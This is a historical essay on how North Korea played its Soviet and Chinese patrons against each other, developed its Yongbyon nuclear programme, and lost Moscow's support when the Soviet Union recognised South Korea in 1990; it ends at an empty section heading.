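# North Korea's loss of Soviet and Chinese support and its turn to nuclear leverage

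## North Korea between Moscow and Beijing, 1948–1985

Kim Il Sung and his comrades founded North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, as a communist state in 1948, in the half of the peninsula that the Soviet army had occupied at the end of the Second World War. It borders both Russia and China, and for about forty years it relied partly on aid from the Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China. For roughly the last thirty of those years, the two donors were rivals, and each wanted to keep North Korea out of the other's camp. Between 1989 and 1992, they ended their rivalry and both recognised South Korea. North Korea lost its subsidised trade, and famine followed. Its existing nuclear programme became its main means of bargaining.

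A patron is a stronger state that gives aid and protection to a weaker one, its client. A client has leverage when the patron would lose something by refusing the client. Abandonment occurs when a patron withdraws support or fails to honour a commitment to its client. In December 1985, North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

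### Early disappointments

Kim began as an obedient client. In January 1950, when he wanted permission to invade South Korea, he told Soviet advisers that for him "the order of Comrade Stalin is law". Weathersby (2008), in *Dependence and Mistrust*, thinks he meant it. Stalin consented, but warned that he would not send Soviet troops to rescue Kim, who would have to ask China for any reinforcements.

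United Nations forces landed behind Kim's lines in September 1950, and the North Korean army fell apart. On 12 October Mao Zedong told Stalin that China could not send troops. Stalin then ordered Kim to take what was left of his forces out of Korea, because he preferred losing the North Korean state to fighting the United States. A day later the Chinese leaders changed their minds and Stalin cancelled the order. Until then Kim had praised Stalin in every paragraph of his speeches, but in his speech to the party that December, Weathersby found only a single bare mention (*North Korea's Relations with Russia*, 2025). Weathersby notes that the speech does not explain the change, so the link to the evacuation order is an inference, though a reasonable one.

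The Chinese troops who saved Kim's government also took over the country's railways and ports and ran much of the war. In 1956, the Soviet Union and China both intervened in his party. The new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told other communist parties to give up the cult of the leader, and some of Kim's colleagues tried to make him comply. Kim had their leaders expelled at a party meeting in August. The following month Moscow sent Anastas Mikoyan and Beijing sent Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in Korea, and together they made Kim criticise himself in public and take the expelled men back. An uprising in Hungary soon distracted both governments, and Kim expelled his opponents again.

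The most important fact about 1956 for the later history is that Moscow and Beijing acted jointly, which left Kim with nobody to turn to. Both also refused him money. Shen and Xia (2012), in *China and the Post-War Reconstruction of North Korea, 1953-1961*, record that Beijing turned down a request for 50 million yuan that September, and that Moscow refused to extend a loan in July 1957, with Khrushchev insisting that Kim clear his debts before he got a new one. China became generous again that autumn, when Mao had begun to see himself as co-leader of the communist world and wanted followers. Mao apologised to Kim for the intervention and offered to withdraw the Chinese army, which left in 1958.

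### The bidding of 1960

By the end of the 1950s the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling over who should lead the communist countries and whether those countries could coexist peacefully with the United States. After this Sino-Soviet split, a patron that refused Kim Il Sung's requests risked losing a neighbour to its rival. The most either patron would give him depended on how much his defection would hurt it, and their hostility raised that limit because one side's loss was now the other's gain.

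On 2 May 1960 Kim asked the Soviet ambassador for more aid, and Moscow balked. Later that month he went secretly to Beijing and praised the Chinese position in its quarrel with Moscow. Two weeks later he had an invitation to Moscow, where Khrushchev had him shown the record of a November 1956 conversation in which Mao had suggested that Kim might turn traitor. Kim was furious, and in July he told his party that China wanted to make Korea a colony. Moscow promptly rewarded him. It promised to keep up deliveries of wheat and cotton, then wrote off 760 million rubles (190 million dollars) of military loans and postponed repayment of another 140 million.

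Chinese diplomats reported the write-off to Beijing, and in October China lent North Korea 420 million rubles for factories and equipment. Premier Zhou Enlai told the North Koreans that repayment could wait ten or twenty years, or be left to later generations. China also sent 230,000 tons of grain that year, during its own famine. Also in October, Khrushchev cancelled a planned visit to Pyongyang. Kim stayed away from the celebrations of the Russian Revolution but attended every event for a visiting Chinese military delegation. On 24 December Moscow signed new long-term agreements on loans and technical aid, covering power stations, an enlarged steelworks, an oil refinery and crude oil to run it.

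### The two treaties of 1961

North Korea signed defence treaties with both the Soviet Union and China in July 1961. Kim Il Sung had wanted a Soviet treaty for years, and he signed one in Moscow on 6 July. Before leaving home, he had told the Chinese ambassador about the plan and offered to travel on to Beijing. His officials then gave the Chinese a draft of the Soviet treaty, which the Chinese used as a model for the one Kim signed with them on 11 July. The *Treaty of Friendship, Co-operation and Mutual Assistance* (1961), as printed in Peking Review, committed China and North Korea to "immediately render military and other assistance by all means at its disposal" if the other came under armed attack. It also barred each country from joining any bloc directed against the other, although Kim had allied himself with China's Soviet rival five days earlier.

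Shen and Xia judge the Chinese guarantee stronger than the Soviet one, partly because the Soviet guarantee, in their reading, took effect only after an actual attack. That contrast looks overdrawn, because the military clause of the Chinese treaty also depends on an armed attack. The treaties differ more clearly in duration, since the Soviet treaty had a ten-year term, while the Chinese one stays in force until both parties agree to change or end it, so neither can lawfully drop it alone.

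Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for this. Wertz (2019), in *China North Korea Relations*, writes that the competition put Kim "in the driver's seat". Shen and Xia, following the South Korean scholar Lee Dong-jun, attribute the Chinese treaty more to China's strategic interest than to Kim's diplomatic skill, saying that Beijing hurried to offer something better after it learned of the Soviet treaty. The record of 1960 and 1961 partly supports both views. Kim timed his visits and snubs carefully, but he had been at least as eager for aid in 1956 and 1957, with much poorer results. Most of the change came from the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, over which he had little control.

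### How far the leverage went

North Korea could lose aid by leaning too far towards either Moscow or Beijing. When Khrushchev attacked the cult of Stalin again in October 1961, Kim took it as an attack on himself and moved towards Beijing. Moscow suspended its yearly 100,000 tons of grain and demanded the goods that North Korea owed it. The North Koreans asked China to make up the shortfall, but China was still recovering from famine and could not supply all they wanted. North Korea moved still closer to China after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Khrushchev's retreat before the United States persuaded Pyongyang that he would not stand up for small allies. Soviet aid stopped altogether in 1963, according to Time's *North Korea: A Change of Course for the Flying Red Horse*. In a document held by the University of Maryland, Soviet officials counted the one-sided turn to China among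 the causes of North Korea's serious economic difficulties.

Khrushchev's fall in 1964 let Kim move back toward Moscow. Soviet Premier Aleksei Kosygin visited Pyongyang in February 1965, and Soviet aid resumed. According to a Wilson Center publication, the North Koreans knew that Beijing disapproved and played down the visit to Chinese diplomats. Relations with China then reached their lowest point during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of political terror that Mao launched in 1966. Red Guards denounced Kim as a pro-Soviet revisionist, and troops reportedly clashed on the border. By 1970 China and North Korea were signing aid agreements again.

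A crisis in 1968 shows more clearly how much Kim had gained since 1956. In January North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the USS *Pueblo*, without consulting Moscow, and Kim then invoked the 1961 treaty to ask for Soviet support if war came. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, summoned Kim, who declined to go and sent his defence minister instead. The Soviets told the minister that the treaty would not drag them into a war with the United States. Kim toned down his talk of war, but in May he was asking the Soviets for 20,000 tons of aluminium, an aluminium plant and faster work on a power station. Weathersby attributes Moscow's patience to the threat from China, which kept the Soviet leaders from trying to discipline Kim with anything like the intervention of 1956.

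### What the patrons supplied

Large-scale aid to North Korea began before the Sino-Soviet split. American bombing had destroyed most of the country's industry during the Korean War, and the whole communist bloc helped to rebuild it. Moscow gave a billion rubles (250 million dollars) in 1953. China cancelled 729 million yuan of wartime debt and gave another 800 million, and its soldiers repaired bridges, dams and houses without pay. According to Soviet reports that Weathersby cites, grants from the Soviet bloc made up 75 percent of all capital investment in the 1954–1956 plan.

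The Soviet Union came to supply fuel and industrial machinery, while China supplied more of the food and consumer goods (Kong 2022, *Support from China*). Together they accounted for at least half of North Korea's foreign trade throughout the Cold War, despite its attempts to find other partners. Both sold to North Korea at what officials called friendship prices, which were below world market prices, often on credit or by barter. Under a 1957 agreement, Moscow also paid more than the world price for North Korean goods, some of which it did not need.

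It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union or China gave more aid. Shen and Xia quote an October 1960 intelligence estimate that put Chinese aid since the war slightly above Soviet aid. Fendler, in *Economic Assistance and Loans from Socialist Countries to North Korea*, cites several Western studies that put China's contribution at half the Soviet one, but warns that no reliable Chinese statistics exist. The lasting effects are easier to compare. Much of China's aid was food, clothing and other consumable goods, while Soviet equipment remained in use. In 1982, plants that the Soviet Union had built or rebuilt still produced 63 percent of North Korea's electricity, half its oil products and a third of its steel.

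North Korea seldom repaid what it borrowed. Its patrons postponed the loans every few years and eventually wrote most of them off. By November 1989 it owed the Soviet Union about 2.2 billion rubles, roughly three-quarters of its total annual foreign trade. Some of the goods it sent as payment were so poor that Soviet officials called them museum pieces, the historian Balázs Szalontai told The Christian Science Monitor for *Files show a stubborn North Korea*. The historian Bernd Schäfer, writing in the CWIHP Bulletin, a journal of Cold War documents, describes East German officials as shocked by the size of North Korea's requests for aid and offended that Pyongyang would not acknowledge what it had received.

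### Self-reliance and imports

The silence about aid had a political purpose. In December 1955 Kim told his propaganda officials to stop arguing over whether to copy Soviet or Chinese methods and to serve the Korean revolution instead. He called this *juche*, usually translated as self-reliance, and it grew into the official ideology. Kim first used it against party rivals with Soviet or Chinese connections. Shen and Xia read it as a claim to political and diplomatic independence that left Kim free to ask for foreign goods, provided the donors did not gain control over him. He kept asking for them, and in May 1968 his ambassador in Moscow credited the country's successes to the spirit of *juche* and, in the same conversation, brought up the shortage of coke for its steel industry.

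North Korea could not produce enough of several goods at home, including coke and crude oil. The government had put heavy industry first, and the resulting factories needed Soviet spare parts and Soviet help to renovate. The country had few exports that anyone outside the communist bloc would buy, so it had little hard currency (money accepted in world trade, such as dollars). It therefore depended on sellers who would accept barter or give credit, mainly its patrons.

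The policy of self-reliance led the government to avoid ordinary trade long after its allies had relaxed similar policies. Weathersby cites the economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, who argue that this made the economy more vulnerable to outside shocks. The contradiction between self-reliance and dependence on imports did Kim little harm while Moscow and Beijing competed, because both kept supplying goods with few conditions.

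### The "Soviet card" and the "South Korea card"

At the end of the 1970s, Chinese leaders saw Soviet power on nearly every side. Soviet divisions stood along China's northern border and in Mongolia. Vietnam had become a Soviet ally in 1978 and then leased Moscow the naval base at Cam Ranh Bay, and in December 1979 Soviet troops went into Afghanistan. In January 1980, China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, told an internal meeting that South Korea, once an enemy, was now a friend of China's friend the United States, while North Korea, once a comrade, was now a friend of China's enemy, the Soviet Union. Huang worried about "a second Vietnam" on China's north-eastern border and about Soviet use of North Korean ports.

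North Korea had what Huang called a "Soviet card". Kim hardly had to use it, because the possibility that he might turn to Moscow was enough for Beijing to send economic and military aid and to keep its distance from South Korea, whose trade and technology would have been useful to China. In January 1979 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, told President Jimmy Carter that China could have no direct contact with the South Koreans.

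Huang added that China also had a "South Korea card". If North Korea leaned towards Moscow, Beijing would cut off all assistance and support the South. This card, too, was more useful as a threat, since recognising South Korea would have pushed Kim into the Soviet camp, as Beijing feared. So China kept the possibility visible without acting on it, a policy Huang compared to a door that was closed but unlocked.

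Kim's leverage over China depended on China's fear of the Soviet Union, and it lost its value when that fear faded after 1985. China kept its own leverage over Kim, which was the option of opening up to South Korea. Without a Soviet threat, Beijing could do this at much lower risk, and it had commercial reasons to want to.

By the early 1980s, China was making tentative contact with South Korea. In July 1982 Deng Xiaoping allowed Chinese and South Koreans to attend multilateral events in each other's countries. When hijackers forced a Chinese airliner to land in South Korea in May 1983, Chinese officials negotiated with the South Korean government for the first time and called the country by its formal name, the Republic of Korea. North Korea's ambassador in Beijing protested that socialist countries had no reason to have relations with the South. Indirect trade between China and South Korea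 kept growing.

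## The nuclear programme before the break, 1956–1990

North Korea's nuclear programme began with Soviet help in 1956, more than thirty years before Moscow withdrew its support. By 1990 the country had a small Soviet research reactor, a larger one built by its own engineers, and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. Kim Il Sung had little leverage over his patrons on nuclear matters. Moscow and Beijing competed for his support with grain, loans and oil, but Moscow refused for nearly twenty years to sell him a nuclear power station, and neither gave him a nuclear weapon.

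### Dubna and the Soviet research reactor

In February 1956 the Soviet Union set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, where scientists from the communist countries could train and work together. North Korea was a founding member, and in March it signed an agreement with Moscow on joint research. South Korea had just concluded a similar agreement with the United States. Szalontai and Radchenko's *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, which is based on Hungarian and Russian diplomatic records, argues that this competition helps explain why Soviet leaders assisted a government they disliked. In September 1959 Moscow also agreed to help build a nuclear research centre, and the North Koreans chose Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, as the site.

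Work on a small research reactor there began in 1962 or 1963, just as Kim was siding with China. Soviet technicians were still building it in 1963, so Time's report that Soviet aid stopped altogether that year cannot be quite right. Other Soviet specialists were studying North Korean uranium ore, and they told the Soviet ambassador, Vasily Moskovsky, that the North Koreans wanted to mine far more than one research reactor could use. Moskovsky suspected that the surplus would go to China's bomb programme and thought the specialists should not be there. Moscow left them in place but instructed them to tell their hosts no more than necessary. Szalontai and Radchenko point out that withdrawing them would have pushed Kim further towards Beijing, and that nuclear cooperation was one inducement China could not match.

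The reactor opened in about 1965. Vladislav Kotlov, who had supervised the centre's construction, recalled in 1994 that his team had trained North Korean specialists and that other North Koreans had studied nuclear physics in the Soviet Union, The Moscow Times reported. Moscow supplied fuel for the reactor until 1990 but got little information in return. By March 1967 Soviet officials were complaining that they had hardly any data on how the North Koreans were running the reactor.

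### Early interest in weapons

In August 1962 Moskovsky told North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Song-chol, about a Soviet proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Pak objected that the Americans had a large stockpile while others were "forbidden even to think about the manufacture of nuclear weapons". A year later the East German ambassador reported that North Koreans were asking whether German universities and institutes could supply information about nuclear weapons. In October 1963 a North Korean engineer asked a Soviet specialist whether his country could make an atomic bomb. When the specialist said that North Korea's economy could not cope, the engineer replied that the workers would do the job without pay for several years.

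These conversations show that some officials and engineers wanted a bomb, but not that Kim had ordered one. The country could not have built one at the time. Moskovsky, who recorded the conversations, also tended to see China behind everything the North Koreans did.

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and North Korea reportedly asked it for help soon afterwards. Radchenko (2015) repeats the story in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis* but cautions that fact is hard to separate from rumour. The story comes largely from the journalist Don Oberdorfer, who cited unnamed sources and wrote that Beijing refused because a bomb would cost too much. The request appears in none of the 53 documents that Szalontai and Radchenko published.

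In 1973, North Vietnam's ambassador in Pyongyang similarly said that China might one day give North Korea tactical nuclear weapons, which are small ones for battlefield use. The Hungarian record of this is third-hand, since the ambassador told an East German colleague, who told the Hungarians. Szalontai and Radchenko think that Beijing probably never meant to supply them, but that North Korean officials found it useful to mention the possibility.

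### The power station Moscow would not sell

North Korea first asked Moscow for a nuclear power station early in 1967, and Moscow refused. That December, its experts asked East Germany, which told them it could not negotiate without Soviet agreement. Other eastern European countries gave much the same answer, including Hungary as late as 1983.

North Korea did need more electricity. In 1968 its factories were staggering their days off to save power. Dams made up about half of the country's generating capacity, and low rainfall cut their output in 1975 and 1976, soon after Moscow had begun to charge its allies more for oil. South Korea started building its first nuclear power station in 1971 and finished it in 1978. It was also interested in nuclear weapons, and Sigal, in *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 1967–2000*, dates the start of Seoul's talks with France about plutonium-extraction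 technology to October 1972.

Early in 1976 a North Korean deputy premier went to Moscow and threatened to suspend economic relations unless the Soviets met all his requests, including one for a nuclear power station. Premier Kosygin told him that the Soviet Union did not accept ultimatums. The Soviets turned down the power station, chiefly for military reasons and because of its cost.

That February, two North Korean diplomats in Budapest told a Hungarian official that their country already had nuclear warheads, made without outside help, and missiles aimed at Seoul, Tokyo and Nagasaki. The claim was false, and there is no sign that the Hungarians believed it. Szalontai and Radchenko think the diplomats expected the Hungarians to pass it on to Moscow, and that it was part of a wider effort to create a war scare and force the great powers to attend to Korea. If so, North Korea was trying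 to get leverage from nuclear weapons long before it could make any. The attempt made Moscow even less willing to sell the power station.

### The home-built reactor and the plutonium route

North Korea then built its own reactor at Yongbyon. Construction began in 1979, according to IAEA information in The Christian Science Monitor's *How did aid first get linked to North Korea's nukes*. The reactor was designed to produce 5 megawatts of electricity, using natural uranium as fuel and graphite to slow the neutrons. In April 1984, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) warned that the finished reactor could produce significant quantities of weapons-grade plutonium, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* by the former CIA analyst Froscher (2019).

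Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases heat and neutrons. Some of the neutrons split more uranium-235 atoms and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 absorbs others and turns, over several days, into plutonium-239, which can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. A light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to keep the reaction going. North Korea could not enrich uranium at the time, but it could mine its own and use it in a graphite reactor without asking Moscow for fuel.

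The amount of plutonium depends mainly on the reactor's heat output. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes a little under one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. At Yongbyon, five megawatts of electricity corresponded to roughly 25 megawatts of heat, so 300 days at full power would give between 6 and 7 kg. Published estimates commonly put the output at about 6 kg a year. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. At 6 kg a year the reactor would take sixteen months to produce that much, and longer if it ran badly. But the plutonium accumulates, and by the spring of 1994, Froscher writes, the fuel in the reactor held enough for four or five bombs.

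Nobody can make a weapon from plutonium while it remains in used reactor fuel. It is a tiny fraction of the fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and waste so radioactive that people can handle the fuel only behind heavy shielding. Inspectors can count the fuel rods and seal their containers. Reprocessing dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. A reprocessing plant alarms inspectors more than a reactor does because separated plutonium is compact, much easier to hide, and brings its holder far closer to a bomb.

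A 1985 US intelligence paper found no evidence of a reprocessing plant in North Korea. By 1987 American analysts were worried about a large building at Yongbyon that satellites had photographed, and in May 1989 US officials told South Korea that the North might have been building a reprocessing plant since 1986.

### The bargain of December 1985

Moscow changed its mind about the power station in the mid-1980s. Diplomatically isolated and under American pressure, it set out in 1984 to repair relations with Kim, and it began sending him modern fighter aircraft. In February 1985 a Soviet planning delegation went to Pyongyang and worked out preliminary terms for a nuclear power station. Moscow would lend $2 billion and North Korea would contribute the same amount. The North Koreans wanted to pay 2 percent interest and finish in five years, while the Soviets wanted 4 to 6 percent and expected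 construction to take ten to twelve years. North Korea agreed to let the IAEA inspect the plant. Its premier told the delegation the project mattered politically as well as economically, because South Korea already had a nuclear power station.

After the CIA's 1984 warning, Washington pressed Moscow to insist that North Korea join the NPT before any sale. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985, and about two weeks later Moscow agreed to supply four power reactors. Radchenko describes them as the type used at Chernobyl, but Froscher calls them light-water reactors. Froscher is more likely to be right, since a Hungarian report on the February talks compares the planned station with the light-water station Moscow was building in Cuba.

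Sources also differ on whether signing the treaty was a condition for getting the reactors. Radchenko writes that Moscow agreed to supply them only if North Korea signed. In an earlier study, he and Szalontai note that the two governments had all but settled the deal ten months before North Korea signed, and conclude that the treaty did not cause the change in Soviet policy. Both accounts can be true, since Moscow seems to have decided on the sale to win Kim back and then used it to obtain his signature. Szalontai and Radchenko add that the Soviets knew they could not control his nuclear programme themselves, so they wanted international agreements to restrict it.

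Neither side got what it had bargained for. The NPT gave North Korea eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The first deadline passed in mid-1987. The IAEA then discovered that it had sent Pyongyang the wrong documents and allowed another eighteen months, which ended in December 1988 without an agreement. The power station's reactors were never built. In the spring of 1988 the North Koreans were asking for the first unit to start by 1993, while the Soviets said that nobody had yet settled on a site and blamed the North Koreans for the delay.

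North Korea came to argue that any inspection at Yongbyon should be accompanied by inspection of American bases in South Korea. Radchenko thinks this was not unreasonable, since the United States kept nuclear weapons there. The treaty, however, did not make safeguards depend on what the Americans did. Because inspections were delayed, the Yongbyon reactor, which started up in 1986, ran for years without inspectors to record how much fuel went in or came out.

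### Energy, weapons or both

Several writers have argued that the programme began as a civilian one. *Peaceful origins of North Korea's nuclear programme in the Cold War period* attributes the work done before 1965 to economic aims, and criticises histories that treat the bomb as the goal from the start. A contributor to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* goes further, arguing that Kim considered only peaceful uses as long as his Soviet and Chinese guarantees were credible. Pak's outburst in August 1962 is hard to reconcile with that view, because it came about a year after both patrons signed defence treaties with North Korea and two months before the Cuban missile crisis shook its faith in Moscow.

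Weathersby, however, told VOA in 2005 that the archives show North Korea trying for decades to obtain nuclear weapons. The 1970s documents she cited concern North Korean requests for nuclear technology from the Soviets, East Germans and Chinese. Much of that technology was for power stations, so these requests are weaker evidence of a weapons plan than the conversations of 1962 and 1963.

The choice of reactor is ambiguous too. A graphite reactor is well suited to making weapons plutonium, and Hungarian diplomats concluded in 1979 that North Korea secretly hoped to be able to build a bomb. But North Korea could not enrich uranium, which left it few other designs to choose from, and it had spent years asking for light-water reactors. It also built its own reactor above ground, at a site known to foreigners. The CIA cited the location in October 1986 as a reason to doubt that the reactor was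 mainly military, and as late as March 1989 it still allowed that the reactor might belong to a civilian power programme. Szalontai and Radchenko conclude that the leadership wanted both electricity and a military option.

That is the most plausible reading, although the military side had become more prominent by the late 1980s. A 5-megawatt reactor could do almost nothing to relieve the power shortage. The station North Korea had requested from Czechoslovakia in 1979 would have produced 88 times as much electricity. But the small reactor could have served as a prototype for the larger ones North Korea was also building. A reprocessing plant is harder to explain as an answer to the shortage, since a country with its own uranium and so few reactors had little need to recover plutonium for fuel.

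### The KGB memo

On 22 February 1990 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, sent the Soviet leadership a secret report on the programme, which the Russian newspaper Izvestia published in June 1994. According to *KGB knew of N Korea nuclear bomb* (Higgins, 1994), the report cited reliable sources as saying that the Yongbyon centre had finished developing a first nuclear explosive device. It added that North Korea did not plan a test, because it wanted to keep the work secret, and that Kim Il Sung's son and chosen successor, Kim Jong Il, was personally in charge.

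Other Russian statements contradict the claim. In a letter of 16 June 1993, which Radchenko found in the Russian state archive, the Foreign Ministry told a parliamentary committee that it had "no information" that North Korea possessed nuclear weapons. A year later, Foreign Minister Andrei Kozyrev said experts thought North Korea needed another three to seven years to build one, according to The Moscow Times' *Clue to North Korea Nuke Ability*. A spokesman for Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader in 1990, said the KGB had been reporting a supposition.

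The Foreign Ministry's statement is not conclusive, because the ministry may never have seen the KGB report. But in the same letter, the ministry cited a conclusion by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the successor to the KGB's foreign branch, that North Korea had a military nuclear programme in an advanced state. The ministry did not attribute any claim of a finished device to that service. The KGB had said in its report that it was taking further steps to verify its information. The meaning of "development" is also unclear, because a team can complete a design without having the plutonium for it. American intelligence estimated in July 1991 that North Korea could have a plutonium device in two to five years.

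The memo is therefore good evidence that the KGB believed in a weapons programme, but not that North Korea had a bomb. In 1990 North Korea had a working source of plutonium, a plant that was nearly able to separate it, and no safeguards agreement. This put it close to nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly soon without yet having done so. When its foreign minister told the Soviets that September that it would seek its own nuclear deterrent, they had reason to take the threat more seriously than the boasts of 1976.

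## Moscow recognises South Korea, 1986–1993

In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev assured the North Koreans that the Soviet Union would "under no circumstances" change its position on South Korea. Four years later he recognised South Korea, expecting large loans from it in return. Kapto (1996), in *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*, takes the promise from a memorandum in which North Korea's foreign minister quoted it to Moscow in September 1990.

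Soviet leaders had valued North Korea since 1945 as a buffer against an attack by Japan or the United States. Weathersby traces the change in this view to the Reykjavik summit with Ronald Reagan, held in the same month as Gorbachev's promise. Afterwards Gorbachev's advisers concluded that the United States no longer threatened the Soviet Union's existence, which made a buffer less useful. North Korea was also expensive to support, and by 1988 it was taking $1.9 billion worth of Soviet goods a year and paying for less than half of them.

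South Korea, meanwhile, had money to lend and goods to sell. Roh Tae-woo, who became its president in February 1988, set out to win recognition from North Korea's allies. He called the policy Nordpolitik, after Ostpolitik, West Germany's earlier opening to the communist east.

### The Olympics and Hungary

Each Korean government claimed to be the only legitimate one, and the Soviet bloc had supported the North's claim so strictly that Soviet-bloc citizens could not visit the South. The Seoul Olympics of September 1988 therefore threatened North Korea's standing. North Korea demanded to host a share of the events, but the International Olympic Committee ruled in October 1987 that all of them would take place in the South. The next month two North Korean agents planted a bomb on a South Korean airliner, killing all 115 people aboard. The Soviet team still competed in Seoul. The Soviet foreign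 minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had told Reagan in March 1988 that it would, and that "there will not be any terrorism".

Just before the 1988 Seoul Olympics, Gorbachev said in a speech at Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, that economic ties with South Korea might become possible. According to Country Studies' *Relations with the Soviet Union*, the Soviet team took home 36 television sets, eleven buses and minibuses, four cars and a copying machine, all gifts from the South Korean company Daewoo.

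Hungary had already gone further, announcing four days before the opening ceremony that it would exchange ambassador-level missions with South Korea. Weathersby writes that Moscow had approved the step and that Seoul paid for it with $625 million in loans. Lim, citing declassified South Korean minutes in *Achievements of the Roh Tae-woo Government's 'Northern Diplomacy'*, reports slightly different terms. On 12 August 1988 South Korea promised $650 million, including a $250 million bank loan and $200 million in direct investment. Full diplomatic relations were to follow once South Korea had delivered half of the support. Eight South Korean banks signed for the first $125 million of the loan in December, and full relations began on 1 February 1989.

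Seoul was paying Hungary far more for recognition than for trade. Trade between the two countries came to about $28 million in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea and Hungary Establish Diplomatic Ties*, and the package was worth roughly 23 times that. North Korea's party newspaper asked whether Hungary was so poor that it had to beg from "the South Korean puppets". The Soviet Union was also short of money, and it could ask Seoul for more than Hungary had.

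### "A Communist's word"

Shevardnadze met North Korea's foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, in December 1988. Kim accused the socialist countries of having met in Moscow and agreed to recognise South Korea, with Hungary going first. He called this "crawling into the tiger's mouth", according to *Diary of Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze* (1988). Stepanov-Mamaladze, an aide to Shevardnadze, had missed that morning's talks and wrote down what he heard about them. Shevardnadze denied that the socialist countries had held such a meeting. He added that the Soviet Union had lost out by having no contacts with South Korea, but South Korea had not.

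Shevardnadze also gave "a Communist's word" that Moscow did not intend to establish diplomatic relations with Seoul. Kapto dates this pledge to December 1986, but he almost certainly meant 1988, since Weathersby also places it after the Olympics. The later date makes the pledge look worse, because Moscow was by then already moving towards Seoul, and in the same talks Shevardnadze complained that the lack of contacts had harmed his country.

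The North Koreans did not believe him. In January 1989 a Soviet adviser told South Korea's trade promotion agency that Kim Il Sung had quarrelled with Shevardnadze and threatened to withdraw every North Korean delegation from Moscow except the embassy, according to declassified South Korean files described in Lee's *The Roh Tae-woo Government Considered 'U.S. Troop Withdrawal' to Establish Diplomatic Relations*. The files also show that in April 1989 a South Korean diplomat told a Soviet Asia specialist that American troops could leave the South if Moscow recognised it, the four powers agreed to cross-recognition, and there were international guarantees. Cross-recognition meant that Moscow and Beijing would recognise South Korea while Washington and Tokyo recognised the North. The specialist replied that Soviet conservatives were criticising the approach to Seoul because it had yet to bring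 concrete benefits.

### San Francisco, June 1990

During 1989 the Soviet Union and South Korea opened trade offices in each other's capitals and added consular sections. In May Gorbachev repaired relations with China, so he no longer had to fear that offending North Korea would drive it to side with a hostile China. That autumn he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall. East Germany's fall alarmed North Korea most, because West Germany, a richer capitalist state of the same nationality, was about to absorb its communist neighbour.

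By early 1990 the Soviet budget deficit had reached 12 percent of GDP, and shortages were causing unrest. In May Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Dobrynin attended an informal conference of retired statesmen in Seoul, with instructions to explore a large loan. He also brought an offer from Gorbachev to meet Roh in the United States. Roh talked of a loan in the billions if Moscow established full relations, but did not name an exact figure.

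The South Koreans code-named the meeting "Taebaeksan" and kept it secret until 31 May. North Korea's foreign ministry warned of "serious political consequences", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev, Roh Hold Historic Postwar Talks*. On 4 June Gorbachev received Roh at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, after keeping him waiting for more than an hour. Roh told reporters afterwards that the road from Seoul to Pyongyang was blocked, so he would go by way of Moscow and Beijing. American officials, who had helped to arrange the meeting, hoped that isolation would force the North to deal with the West.

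### Shevardnadze in Pyongyang

Moscow had already decided to recognise South Korea when Shevardnadze flew to Pyongyang on 2 September 1990 to consult the North Koreans about it. When Kim Yong Nam realised during the talks that the decision had been made, there was what Kapto calls "a real explosion". He interrupted the talks several times to get instructions from Kim Il Sung. Shevardnadze said he would have left the ambassador to deliver the news if he had known how his hosts would receive him. Kim Il Sung refused to see Shevardnadze, who left early for Japan, where the emperor received him at once.

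On the second day Kim Yong Nam read out and handed over a memorandum, which began with the broken promises. Kim then argued that recognition would by itself cancel the 1961 defence treaty, which required the two governments to consult on important international questions. Moscow had not consulted Pyongyang before changing its policy towards South Korea in September 1988 or before the meeting with Roh in San Francisco. Kim said that without the treaty North Korea would have to solve its problems alone. Since the United States kept nuclear weapons in the South, North Korea would have to develop weapons to counter them, and therefore leave the NPT. He added that Shevardnadze knew better than anyone what would then happen to the NPT.

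Kim also accused Moscow of joining an American and South Korean plot to open up the North and swallow it "along the German lines". He further threatened that North Korea would recognise Soviet republics that were declaring their sovereignty, arguing that Moscow had set the precedent by accepting the "reality" of two Koreas. It would also support Japan's claim to the Northern Territories, the islands north of Hokkaido that Soviet troops had occupied in 1945.

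Kapto published his account six years later, and the mistaken date shows that it is not fully reliable. Weathersby's version, which relies on Oberdorfer, agrees with Kapto's on the republics and the end of the alliance but is less precise about weapons. She writes that North Korea would no longer consider itself bound by earlier pledges not to develop any type of weapon.

The threats failed as compellence, the use of threats to make another state do something. They were meant to stop recognition, or at least make it more damaging for Moscow, but they hastened it. Later that month South Korea's foreign minister, Choi Ho-joong, asked Shevardnadze at the United Nations to bring the date forward. Shevardnadze, still offended, agreed to 30 September. Moscow also told Pyongyang to pay for its oil in hard currency, a demand that Weathersby links to the threat about the republics.

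### Which threats North Korea carried out

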